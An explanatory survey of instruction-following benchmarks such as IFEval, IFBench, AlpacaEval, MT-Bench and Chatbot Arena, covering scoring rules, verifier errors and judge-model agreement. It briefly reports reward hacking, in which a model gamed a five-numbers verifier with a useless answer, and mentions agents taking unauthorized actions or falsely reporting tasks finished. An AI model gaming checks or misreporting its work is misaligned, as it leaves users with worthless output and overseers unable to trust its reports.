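# Instruction-following evaluation for aligned language models: what benchmarks measure and where they mislead

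## What instruction-following tests try to measure

Instruction-following evaluation measures how well a language model does what a prompt asks. Many prompts attach conditions to a task, such as a summary in three bullet points or a cover letter that never mentions salary. Researchers have built many benchmarks to test this, and developers often quote the scores when they release a model. Benchmarks mark responses differently, and a model can do well under one marking scheme and badly under another, so interpreting a score requires knowing what the scheme counts.

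### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next word of text, much of it from the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions. Post-training is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant.

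A team at OpenAI used three steps to train GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to follow instructions. First, contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its responses earned higher scores from the reward model. The contractors preferred the output of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

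Later developers kept SFT and varied what comes after it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that rewards responses it can check, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, SFT teaches a model to produce answers of the right form, while reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts the model already makes.

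Developers need to measure instruction following largely because training pipelines have become long. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group at Amazon trained an open model in eight successive stages. Every stage changes the same parameters, so one stage can undo the gains of another, and the group compared the model after each stage with the version that stage started from. The instruction-following stage raised the model's score on IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that programs can check, from 63.8 to 77.8. After four more stages, on tool use, coding, search and general response quality, the model scored 76.9, which showed the group that most of the gain had survived.

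In the same stage, Chang and colleagues rewarded the model only when a response passed every item on a checklist, which is also how several benchmarks score responses. The details of scoring matter because using a scoring rule as a training target trains any flaw in the rule into the model.

### Prompts, responses, scoring and averaging

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *request* in a prompt, which is the task itself, from the *constraints*, which are the conditions the response has to meet. For example, if a prompt asks a model to explain photosynthesis in under 100 words, use the word "sunlight", and write for a young child, the request is to explain photosynthesis, and the constraints are the word limit, the keyword and the tone.

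A *verifier* is a short program that checks whether a response meets a constraint, such as a word count or the inclusion of "sunlight". No dependable program exists for constraints like "suits a young child", so a benchmark needs a *judge model*, a language model that scores a response or compares it with another. A *rubric* is a list of yes/no criteria written for one prompt. A judge model checks the response against each criterion, sometimes with verifiers handling the mechanical ones.

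An instruction-following benchmark consists of a set of prompts, a model's responses to them, a rule for scoring each response, and a way of averaging the scores. The responses depend on settings as well as on the model, so a published score applies to a model run with particular settings. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before it answered raised its pass rate on their benchmark from 22.3% to 37.6%.

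Averaging looks like bookkeeping, but it can move a score a long way. Suppose a model receives two prompts. One has a single constraint, which the model meets, and the other has three, of which it meets two. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which every constraint is met, so the model gets 50%. Instruction-level accuracy pools all the constraints, and the model gets three out of four, or 75%. Xu and colleagues write the stricter rule as a product. If $v_j(x,r)$ equals 1 when response $r$ to prompt $x$ meets constraint $j$, and 0 when it does not, then for $k$ constraints

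$$\text{pass}(x,r)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j(x,r),$$

and one missed constraint brings the whole product to zero. Prompts with many constraints are harder under this rule even if the model is no worse at any single constraint.

### One response, three verdicts

Suppose a model responds to the photosynthesis prompt with these 46 words:

Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert light energy into chemical energy. Chlorophyll in the leaves absorbs sunlight, which powers a reaction between carbon dioxide and water. This reaction produces glucose, which the plant uses for growth, and oxygen, which it releases into the air.

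A rival model's response is 130 words long. It describes the leaf as a tiny kitchen with sunlight for a stove, where the plant cooks its lunch from air and water.

If we first score the two responses by program, the textbook response wins. It has fewer than 100 words and contains "sunlight", so it passes both verifiers. The kitchen response contains the keyword but exceeds the word limit, so it fails. Tone doesn't affect the result, because a benchmark that relies on programs has to leave out constraints that programs can't check.

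Some benchmarks give a judge model the prompt and both responses and ask which response is better. The judge might well prefer the kitchen response, despite its thirty extra words, because a child would enjoy the explanation. If it assigns a probability of 0.25 to the textbook response being better (an invented but plausible figure), the kitchen response wins on this prompt. The benchmark averages that probability over all its prompts to get a win rate.

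A rubric for the prompt could have four criteria:

| Criterion | Textbook response | Kitchen response |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how plants use light to make food | yes | yes |
| Has fewer than 100 words | yes | no |
| Contains the word "sunlight" | yes | yes |
| Is easy for a young child to follow | no | yes |

Each response meets three of the four criteria, so both fail if the benchmark gives credit only for meeting all four.

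None of these verdicts is mistaken. Someone fitting the text on a museum label cares about the 100 words and would agree with the program. A parent reading aloud at bedtime would choose the kitchen version. A children's magazine editor with a strict page layout would send both back. The prompt alone doesn't show which of these people wrote it.

### Who defends which scoring rule

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), a group largely at Google, introduced IFEval, a benchmark made entirely of constraints that a program can check. They observed that the standard of success for an instruction such as "write with a funny tone" is unclear, so two careful readers can disagree about whether a model followed it. Human marking is slow and expensive, and a judge model may be wrong. They chose to cover fewer kinds of instruction so that anyone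 could reproduce the verdicts.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, are concerned instead with open-ended requests, such as a request for an explanation, which have too many good answers for a fixed set of reference answers to cover. Their benchmark, AlpacaEval, therefore has a judge model compare each response with that of a fixed baseline model. The goal is to approximate human preference as measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of two anonymous models, because live human votes cost too much to collect during development. AlpacaEval is named after Alpaca, the model it was first used to help develop.

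*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) argues that many real instructions are too open-ended for a script to check and too complicated for a judge model to grade without guidance. Human experts write a set of criteria for each prompt, and a judge model checks the response against them one at a time. This lets the score reflect tone and context and shows which criteria a response missed, but it also makes the score depend on who wrote the criteria.

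The disagreement is partly about what an instruction is. If following one is a matter of fact, like keeping to a word limit, a program is the right way to check it and a judge only adds noise. If it means giving users the response they would be happiest with, only comparing whole responses can measure it, since an explanation can meet every listed condition and still be dull or confusing. Using a rubric assumes that the important part of a good response can be written down in advance. In practice, researchers mix the methods. Xu and colleagues, for instance, recommend using programs to check format and a judge with a rubric to check meaning.

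### Whether the score tracks the ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. It breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon (here, instruction following), a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and the claim people make from the result. If the connection between any of these is weak, the score doesn't adequately support the claim, even if it was calculated correctly.

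The one-word response "Sunlight" passes both verifiers for the photosynthesis prompt. Real models give similar responses. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that it handled well on its own, with an average rating of 9.33 out of 10 from three judge models. When they added the constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which satisfied the verifier but received a rating of 2.00. The pass shows that the model can produce five numbers, but it is almost no evidence that the model follows instructions.

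Whether a score is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. "This model kept to 90% of the word limits on this test" needs little support beyond a working verifier, but "This model is good at following instructions" needs an argument that the prompts resemble what people ask for, that the scoring covers what they care about, and that nothing irrelevant raises the score. For example, a judge model that favours long responses regardless of content can inflate a win rate, and a rubric's author can forget to include something people care about.

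Benchmark designers often don't show that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with 29 expert reviewers and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of this, known as construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as the capability.

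Some tests of other abilities also measure instruction following. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% require a specific output format. A model that solves a maths problem but puts the answer in the wrong place can lose the mark, so the maths score partly measures how well the model follows formatting rules.

### Following instructions and being aligned

Even a perfectly valid measure of instruction following would not show whether the model should have complied. Suppose the photosynthesis prompt kept its word limit and keyword but asked for a phishing email offering cheap holidays in the sun. An 80-word email that mentions sunlight would pass both verifiers, while a polite refusal that doesn't mention it would fail the keyword verifier.

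Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, define instruction following as bringing a model's behaviour into line with the wording and procedure of an instruction, without necessarily judging whether the request is acceptable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by itself doesn't distinguish acceptable requests from unacceptable ones either, since imitation can teach a model to write a helpful tutorial or a deceptive email equally well.

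Alignment is a broader and more disputed goal than instruction following. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or moral values. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't intend, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Intentions are a better target, but people also intend foolish and harmful things, so Gabriel goes on to consider interests and values.

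Instructions and needs also differ in ordinary work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 records of people working with AI agents on software. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. In one example, a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through already, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice. A test that checked only the stated requirements would still count this as a success.

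Following instructions can also make a model less honest. *Pander Score* (2026) compares how models respond to doubtful claims in conversation and to similar claims assumed in instructions. When given instructions, all 18 models went along with assumptions they would have contested in conversation. This is often harmless, as when someone preparing for a debate wants talking points for one side. It's worse when a doctor who has misread the symptoms asks for a report that justifies sending the patient home. A model could write the report and flag the doubt, but a verifier that checks the word count would give the same score whether or not it did.

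Developers' own rules rank compliance below other aims. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, states that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following" and that safety and ethics should generally come before helpfulness when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar order, in which each instruction has a level of authority and safety limits outrank a user's request for help making a bomb. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's separate evaluations of how well models follow the Model Spec, which cover conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty and style.

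## The case for constraints that a program can check

Zhou and colleagues wanted a test whose results two laboratories could compare. A second panel of human raters may mark the same responses differently, and a judge model's verdicts depend on which model is used. A short program gives the same response the same verdict whoever runs it, and anyone who doubts the verdict can read the code. The program also shows which constraint failed, so a developer can see, for example, that a model handles keywords well but does poorly on sentence counts.

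Zhou and colleagues argued for constraints that a program can check, but did not measure how badly judge models do the same job. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*. They collected 820 responses, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 broke at least one constraint. Each instruction mixed constraints that code can check, such as a word count, with constraints on tone or topic. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, judged each response as a whole and wrongly accepted 347 of the 429 bad ones. A more elaborate prompt cut that number to 41, but the model then wrongly rejected 173 of the 391 good ones.

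A narrower comparison from the same experiment is more informative because only the handling of the checkable constraints differed. In both versions, GPT-4.1 split the instruction into separate constraints, and a logic solver combined the verdicts. When the model judged every constraint itself, it wrongly accepted 81 responses and wrongly rejected 49. When it wrote code for the checkable constraints and judged only the rest, the errors fell to 23 and 18. Su and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. A newer judge would probably make fewer such mistakes, but there would still be little reason to use one to count words, since a one-line program can do it with almost no computation.

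### How IFEval works

IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups. Zhou and colleagues picked types they thought were easy to verify or common in real use.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Respond only in Korean |
| Length | 4 | Answer with at least 400 words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly four bullet points |
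| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it |
| Change of case | 3 | Use only lower-case letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Most types have a blank to fill, such as the number of words or the keyword, so one type produces many different constraints.

Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with making test prompts by adding constraints to a request such as "write an essay". Constraints chosen at random can conflict, for example when one requires five paragraphs and another requires fewer than 20 words. And if every word limit is phrased the same way, a model may do well only because it can follow that particular phrasing.

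The researchers built the prompts in four steps. They first attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each request. They then used a language model, given a few examples, to identify illogical prompts, which they removed. They used a similar method to reword the remaining prompts so that the same constraint appeared in different phrasings. Finally, they read and edited each prompt, producing a set of 541.

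Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the version in a UK government collection of tests, gives a typical prompt. The model must summarize the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted section titles. Three short programs can mark the response: one counts the words, one searches for commas, and one counts the stretches of text between asterisks, which models usually use for highlighting.

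### Four scores from one set of responses

Zhou and colleagues report four accuracies, and an invented test with three prompts shows how they differ. The first prompt asks for a response in lower case. The second asks for at least 300 words and no commas. The third asks for exactly four bullet points, the word "budget", and the closing phrase "I do like the cake". A model meets every constraint except the closing phrase.

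The model has met five constraints out of six, so its instruction-level accuracy is 5/6, or 83.3%. It has met all the constraints on two prompts out of three, so its prompt-level accuracy is 2/3, or 66.7%. *IFHierBench* (2026), a later benchmark, borrows both measures from IFEval. With the 0-or-1 verdicts $v_j$ and their product $\text{pass}$ from the previous section, the two measures for $N$ prompts, the $i$-th with $k_i$ constraints, are

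$$A_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{\sum_i \text{pass}(x_i,r_i)}{N},\qquad A_{\text{inst}}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j\le k_i} v_j(x_i,r_i)}{\sum_i k_i}.$$

Prompt-level accuracy depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. If the model had missed all three constraints on the third prompt, instruction-level accuracy would drop to 3/6 while prompt-level accuracy stayed at 2/3. If it had missed one constraint on each prompt, instruction-level accuracy would again be 3/6, but prompt-level accuracy would be zero.

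The other two accuracies come from a more forgiving check of each constraint. Suppose the model wrote the closing phrase, but in bold. Markdown, the plain-text code that chatbots use for formatting, marks bold text with two asterisks on each side. A program that compares the end of the response with the required phrase, character by character, reports a failure because of the extra asterisks. Zhou and colleagues give nearly the same example and treat it as a false failure, since a person reading the formatted response would see the phrase.

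Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks edited copies, and it accepts a constraint if any copy passes. There are three edits:

1. Remove the symbols that mark bold and italic text.
2. Delete the first line, which is often an opener such as "Sure, here it is:".
3. Delete the last line, which is often a sign-off such as "Hope it helps."

Each edit alone gives one copy, which makes three. The three possible pairs of edits give three more, and all the edits together give another. With the unedited response, that makes eight versions. If $T_t(r)$ is version $t$ of response $r$, and $v_j$ is the strict verdict on constraint $j$ for prompt $x$, the loose verdict is

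$$v_j^{\text{loose}}(x,r)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8} v_j\big(x,T_t(r)\big).$$

Because the unedited response is one of the eight versions checked, a loose score can never be lower than the strict one. In the invented test, removing the asterisks lets the closing phrase pass, and both loose accuracies rise to 100%. The same edit would also remove any bullet points marked with asterisks, but this would not lower the score, because each constraint is scored separately and the bullet points would still pass in the unedited version.

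Loose scoring also creates false passes. Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis in at most 50 words, and the model writes a 46-word explanation below the line "Sure, here is an explanation of photosynthesis that a young child will enjoy:". That line adds 13 words, so the response has 59 words and fails strict scoring. Loose scoring passes it because deleting the first line brings the count back to 46, but the whole response still wouldn't fit in a form with a 50-word limit. Zhou and colleagues knew this could happen with word counts and recommended loose accuracy only as a complement to strict accuracy.

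They tested two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Google's small PaLM 2 S. The table gives the models' results in percent, after those of the invented test.

| | Prompt-level strict | Instruction-level strict | Prompt-level loose | Instruction-level loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test | 66.7 | 83.3 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.4 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1 | 55.8 | 47.0 | 59.1 |

For both real models, scoring individual constraints instead of whole prompts changed the score more than switching from strict to loose checking did. PaLM 2 S's highest score is 16 points above its lowest, even though both come from the same responses. An "IFEval score" is therefore hard to compare with other scores unless it comes with the name of the measure.

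### IFBench

By 2025 IFEval had become too easy to distinguish good models from one another, and some developers were generating training data from its 25 constraint types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether models could follow constraints they had not been trained on. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on it.

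IFBench has 58 new types of constraint. Some came from language model users, who described what they had tried to make the models do. The researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those they could easily pair with a Python verifier. The constraints are much stranger than IFEval's. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, another requires words whose lengths are all prime numbers, and another requires brackets nested at least five levels deep.

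Pyatkin and colleagues attached most of these constraints to real user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used requests left out of its public release, so a model was unlikely to have seen either the request or the constraint in training. Human annotators then checked that each pair made sense, since a constraint about code doesn't suit a request for a summary. The researchers also looked for prompts where a model could satisfy the constraint only by abandoning the request. The final set has 300 prompts, with one or two constraints each. One group of constraints has no separate request because the constraint is the whole task, such as counting from 10 to 50 and printing only the multiples of seven.

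The benchmark has two settings. In the single-turn setting, one message contains both the request and the constraint. In the multi-turn setting, the conversation already contains a request and a response, and the user then asks the model to rewrite that response to meet a constraint. The model can then edit a finished text instead of working out what to say and how to say it at the same time.

Ai2 (2026), the institute where most of the IFBench team works, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis added the test to its Intelligence Index, which combines several evaluations into one score. Other organisations run the test themselves, including Liquid AI, whose *IFBench* page reports prompt-level loose accuracy averaged over five attempts at each prompt. Repetition is useful because a model rarely writes the same response twice, even though a verifier always scores identical responses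 the same way. More attempts can't make up for a small set of prompts, though. With 300 prompts, a score near 50% can have a 95% margin of error of almost six percentage points either way.

Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of IFBench's constraints may seem "unnatural or contrived". Few people need a paragraph in which every word has a prime number of letters, for example. The constraints are unusual so that a model has to read and apply rules it hasn't seen before. Using unusual constraints also makes an IFBench score weaker evidence of how well a model follows ordinary requests.

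### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier is an English sentence translated into code, and the translation can be faulty. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed IFEval by hand, with help from user-reported problems, and listed 49 of its 541 prompts (about 9%) for revision.

That is the rate of flawed prompts, and the rate of wrong verdicts must be lower. Twenty-nine of the 49 flawed prompts ask for all capitals or all lower case without mentioning English, although the verifier also requires English. Models normally reply in English to English prompts, so the mismatch seldom affects the verdict. A few other prompts give wrong verdicts only for certain responses. One asks for at least five sections, but its verifier accepts exactly five, so a response with six sections follows the prompt and still fails.

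Eleven prompts have worse faults. Five contradict the verifier's settings. One of these requires the letter "o" at least six times, but the verifier passes only responses that use it fewer than six times. The other six contain constraints that no response can satisfy together, such as repeating a passage that contains commas while avoiding commas. A model that followed every prompt exactly, wherever possible, would fail all eleven under strict scoring and score about 98%. That two-point loss hardly mattered when GPT-4 scored 77%, but it is about half the gap between a perfect score and the 95.9% that Dong and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

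Loose scoring can accidentally pass responses to some of the impossible prompts. If the model repeats the passage on the first line, commas included, and writes the rest without commas, the unedited response passes the repetition check and the copy without its first line passes the comma check. The prompt then counts as a full success, although no version of the response meets both constraints.

To find out how often a verifier misjudges real responses, people have to mark responses themselves, not just review prompts, and compare their marks with the program's. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which introduces a benchmark with verifiers much like IFEval's, reports an audit of 19 verifiers against labels that people assigned without seeing the program's verdicts, with 15 to 31 responses per verifier. Eighteen verifiers agreed with the labels every time, though one did so only after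 the researchers fixed a bug. The other, which checks whether a response names at least two sources, wrongly failed three of 15 responses. Unlike counting bullet points, recognising a named source takes some understanding of the text.

The samples are small, but the three remaining errors are all false failures. If that holds more widely, strict scores slightly understate how well models meet constraints. The effect may also vary by model, since one that often puts key phrases in bold will lose more marks to literal checks than one that writes plain text.

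The evidence on IFBench consists of individual cases, some of which are false passes. Its constraints are harder to translate into code because they involve features such as syllables, alliteration and nested quotations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page, which shows responses with their verdicts, includes a prompt that asks for quotes within quotes within quotes, at least three levels deep. The response has only two levels, a single-quoted phrase inside a double-quoted sentence, but its verdict is "correct". The page doesn't explain why. One possible cause is that a simple program can't distinguish an apostrophe from a single quotation mark.

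Human checking doesn't remove all such errors. RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, includes a set of prompts with IFBench constraints, each with one response that supposedly meets the constraint and three that don't. Its makers checked the labels with verifiers and then by hand. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) still found wrong labels in this set. One prompt required ten palindromes of at least five letters each, and the response labeled correct didn't meet that requirement.

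Xu and colleagues, who reuse IFBench's verifiers in their own benchmark, investigated whether one of them was broken. It checks for a story of 26 sentences, each starting with the next letter of the alphabet. Twelve models failed in all 369 attempts, but two Gemini models then passed in six of 62. Because those passes showed that a response can satisfy the verifier, Xu and colleagues concluded that the task is very hard. The verifier could still have rejected some correct stories, as a program would if it mistook the full stop in "Dr." for the end of a sentence.

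Verifiers also change. When Xu and colleagues updated their copy of the IFBench code to the latest version, the reference responses for three of their tasks no longer passed. They kept the tasks and counted them as failures for every model. Three tasks barely affect a benchmark of more than a thousand, but they show that two laboratories can be sure of getting the same verdict on a response only if they run the same version of the program.

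Even counting depends on conventions. A typical English verifier counts words by splitting the text at spaces. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the same program would count a whole sentence as one word. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that read images in Chinese and English, therefore uses separate verifiers for the two languages and counts characters in Chinese.

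### What a program can't check

One sample prompt in the IFEval paper asks who built the first artificial ice rink. The response must give the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words, but the verifier checks only the word limit. The sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876, and it passes. It would also have passed with the wrong name or without the year.

Constraints on tone are missing for a different reason. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark modelled on IFEval, excludes constraints such as "use formal register" and "avoid clichés" because a program would need a complete list of informal expressions or clichés to check them. Any real list would be incomplete, so a model could use a cliché that wasn't on it and pass. The benchmark's Portuguese constraints avoid this problem because they depend only on surface features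 of the text. One asks for words ending in "-inho", which usually marks a diminutive, and the verifier accepts any word with that ending, so "vinho" (wine) counts as well as "gatinho" (kitten).

Su and colleagues had language models sort constraints into those that code could check and those that needed a judge. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, often put constraints on a text's topic in the first group, although topic is a question of meaning, and then wrote code to check them. To check that a text was about education, its program looked for the word "education". That test could fail an essay on how schools teach reading and would pass a recipe that mentioned the word once.

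The intended audience raises the same difficulty. A program can measure the length of words and sentences, but short sentences about chlorophyll and glucose can still baffle a young child. The method also doesn't check relevance or truth. A response containing only the required numbers can pass. None of the three checks on the Raymond III prompt compares the summary with the Wikipedia page, so a model with no access to the page could invent the Count's life and pass all three.

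Dong and colleagues say a model must reliably handle simple, checkable constraints before it can follow more complex instructions. A model that can't keep to a word limit has failed at something the user asked for, whatever else it does well. This is a good reason to take low scores seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust high ones, because researchers choose constraints partly for being easy to check. Zhou and colleagues gave ease of checking as one of their two reasons for including a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues, who discarded candidates they couldn't easily verify in Python, acknowledge that many of the constraints people use in practice can't be checked this way. A model could improve on every constraint in both benchmarks without getting better at the ones the researchers left out.

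## The case for asking which response is better

People who favour preference scoring think an answer's quality depends mostly on things programs can't check. Someone who asks for a child-friendly explanation of photosynthesis within a word limit cares about the whole explanation, not just its length. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is extremely difficult to write a rule-based program to score open-ended answers, and treats people's preferences as a direct measure of a chatbot's usefulness.

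One of their examples asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, with three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model with only pretraining, wrote three numbered items that mostly repeated that the money supply would increase. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. A verifier that counted the examples would pass both responses. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred Vicuna's, as almost anyone would. But it also called that response accurate, even though Vicuna wrote that the purchases might push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down.

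Defenders of preference scoring also argue that comparing is easier than grading. Most people could say whether a young child would prefer the textbook explanation of photosynthesis or the one that describes the leaf as a kitchen, but far fewer could say whether the kitchen version deserves a seven or an eight. Two people who agree on the order might still use the scale differently. A comparison also doesn't require people to agree beforehand on what a good answer contains.

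### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 fixed instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into a web demo of Alpaca. Dubois and colleagues describe the version from 2024, which works as follows:

1. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to an instruction.
2. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, receives the instruction and both responses in random order.
3. The judge outputs the probability that the tested model's response is the better one.
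4. The benchmark averages this probability over all the instructions.

If $p_i$ is the probability for instruction $i$, and there are $N$ instructions, then

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i.$$

Here is an invented test with four prompts. The model wrote the textbook explanation of photosynthesis and the baseline wrote the kitchen one.

| Prompt | Probability that the model's response is better |
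|---|---|
| Explain photosynthesis to a young child in under 100 words | 0.25 |
| Write a cover letter that never mentions salary | 0.90 |
| Suggest a name for a bakery | 0.55 |
| Summarize an article in three bullet points | 0.70 |

The probabilities add up to 2.40, so the win rate is 60%. The judge favours the model on three of the four prompts, but the bakery prompt counts for little more than a tie. Swapping the models' roles would give the baseline 40%, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

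A win rate depends on the baseline as much as on the model. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model in early 2024, had a win rate of only 29.0% because its opponent was GPT-4 Turbo, and it would have done better against a weaker one. A win rate also doesn't show whether either response was acceptable, since one of the two cover letters wins even if both are unacceptable because they mention salary.

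### MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, in which a judge model can rate each response separately. It has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and role-play, and every question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 rates each response out of ten, and a model's score is the average of its 160 ratings. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and LLaMA-13B 2.61.

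A short program could check with near-perfect accuracy whether every sentence starts with the letter A. The MT-Bench judge has to notice any sentence that breaks the rule and decide how much that matters in a rating that also covers the quality of the writing. A score of seven could go to a dull post that follows the rule or a lively one that breaks it twice.

Rating responses separately takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs but need only a hundred sets of ratings. AlpacaEval also avoids comparing every pair, by comparing each model with a single baseline. Zheng and colleagues warn that separate ratings may miss small differences between two responses and would probably shift more than comparisons if the judge model changed.

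The ratings pick up changes that older tests barely register. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The MT-Bench gain is easy to believe, because pretrained models often fail to answer questions directly. Zheng and colleagues describe it more cautiously, as the model quickly learning a style that GPT-4 prefers.

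### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users judge responses to their own prompts. Two anonymous models respond, the user votes for the better response, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed don't count towards the rankings, so a model can't gain from its maker's reputation.

The site converts votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that a user prefers A's response is

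$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. The site first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a move to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same kind of formula but fits all the ratings at once to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Two models that have never been compared directly can still be ranked by their results against shared opponents.

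The fit can also be inaccurate. Michigan Engineering News' *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that tested several rating systems on comparisons not used to fit them. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and it could overrate new models. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results.

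The platform changed its name from LMArena to Arena on 28 January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users. It began as a research project at UC Berkeley and is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks. On 22 November, its text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon in second place. By the formula above, users would prefer the leader's response to the runner-up's 51% of the time, and to the fifteenth-place model's only 55% of the time.

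Some votes now come from people who did not set out to compare models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that since March the site has turned 10% of ordinary single-model chats into comparisons, and that it began counting these votes in May. They involve more coding and instruction following than the other votes. Voters in these chats tended to favour the response on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies had an advantage, so Arena added terms to the fit to cancel both effects. It has also added leaderboards that don't rely on votes alone. One, launched in October, measures how often AI agents take unauthorized actions or falsely report that they have finished a task.

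### How well judges agree with people

A judge model is useful only if its preferences resemble people's. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare responses to MT-Bench questions, and gave GPT-4 the same comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time.

A model that sides with the majority agrees with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose 80% of people prefer the kitchen explanation. A judge that always picks it agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 68% of the time, because both prefer the kitchen version 64% of the time (0.8²) and both prefer the textbook one 4% of the time (0.2²).

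Both published figures leave out ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. Only 859 of 1,343 votes remained in the comparison between GPT-4 and people. With the rest included and counted as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, where random verdicts would give 33%. Rating each response separately also produced 85% agreement once ties were left out, but it produced more ties. In this experiment, at least, comparing responses settled more cases than grading them separately, but the resulting verdicts matched people's no more often.

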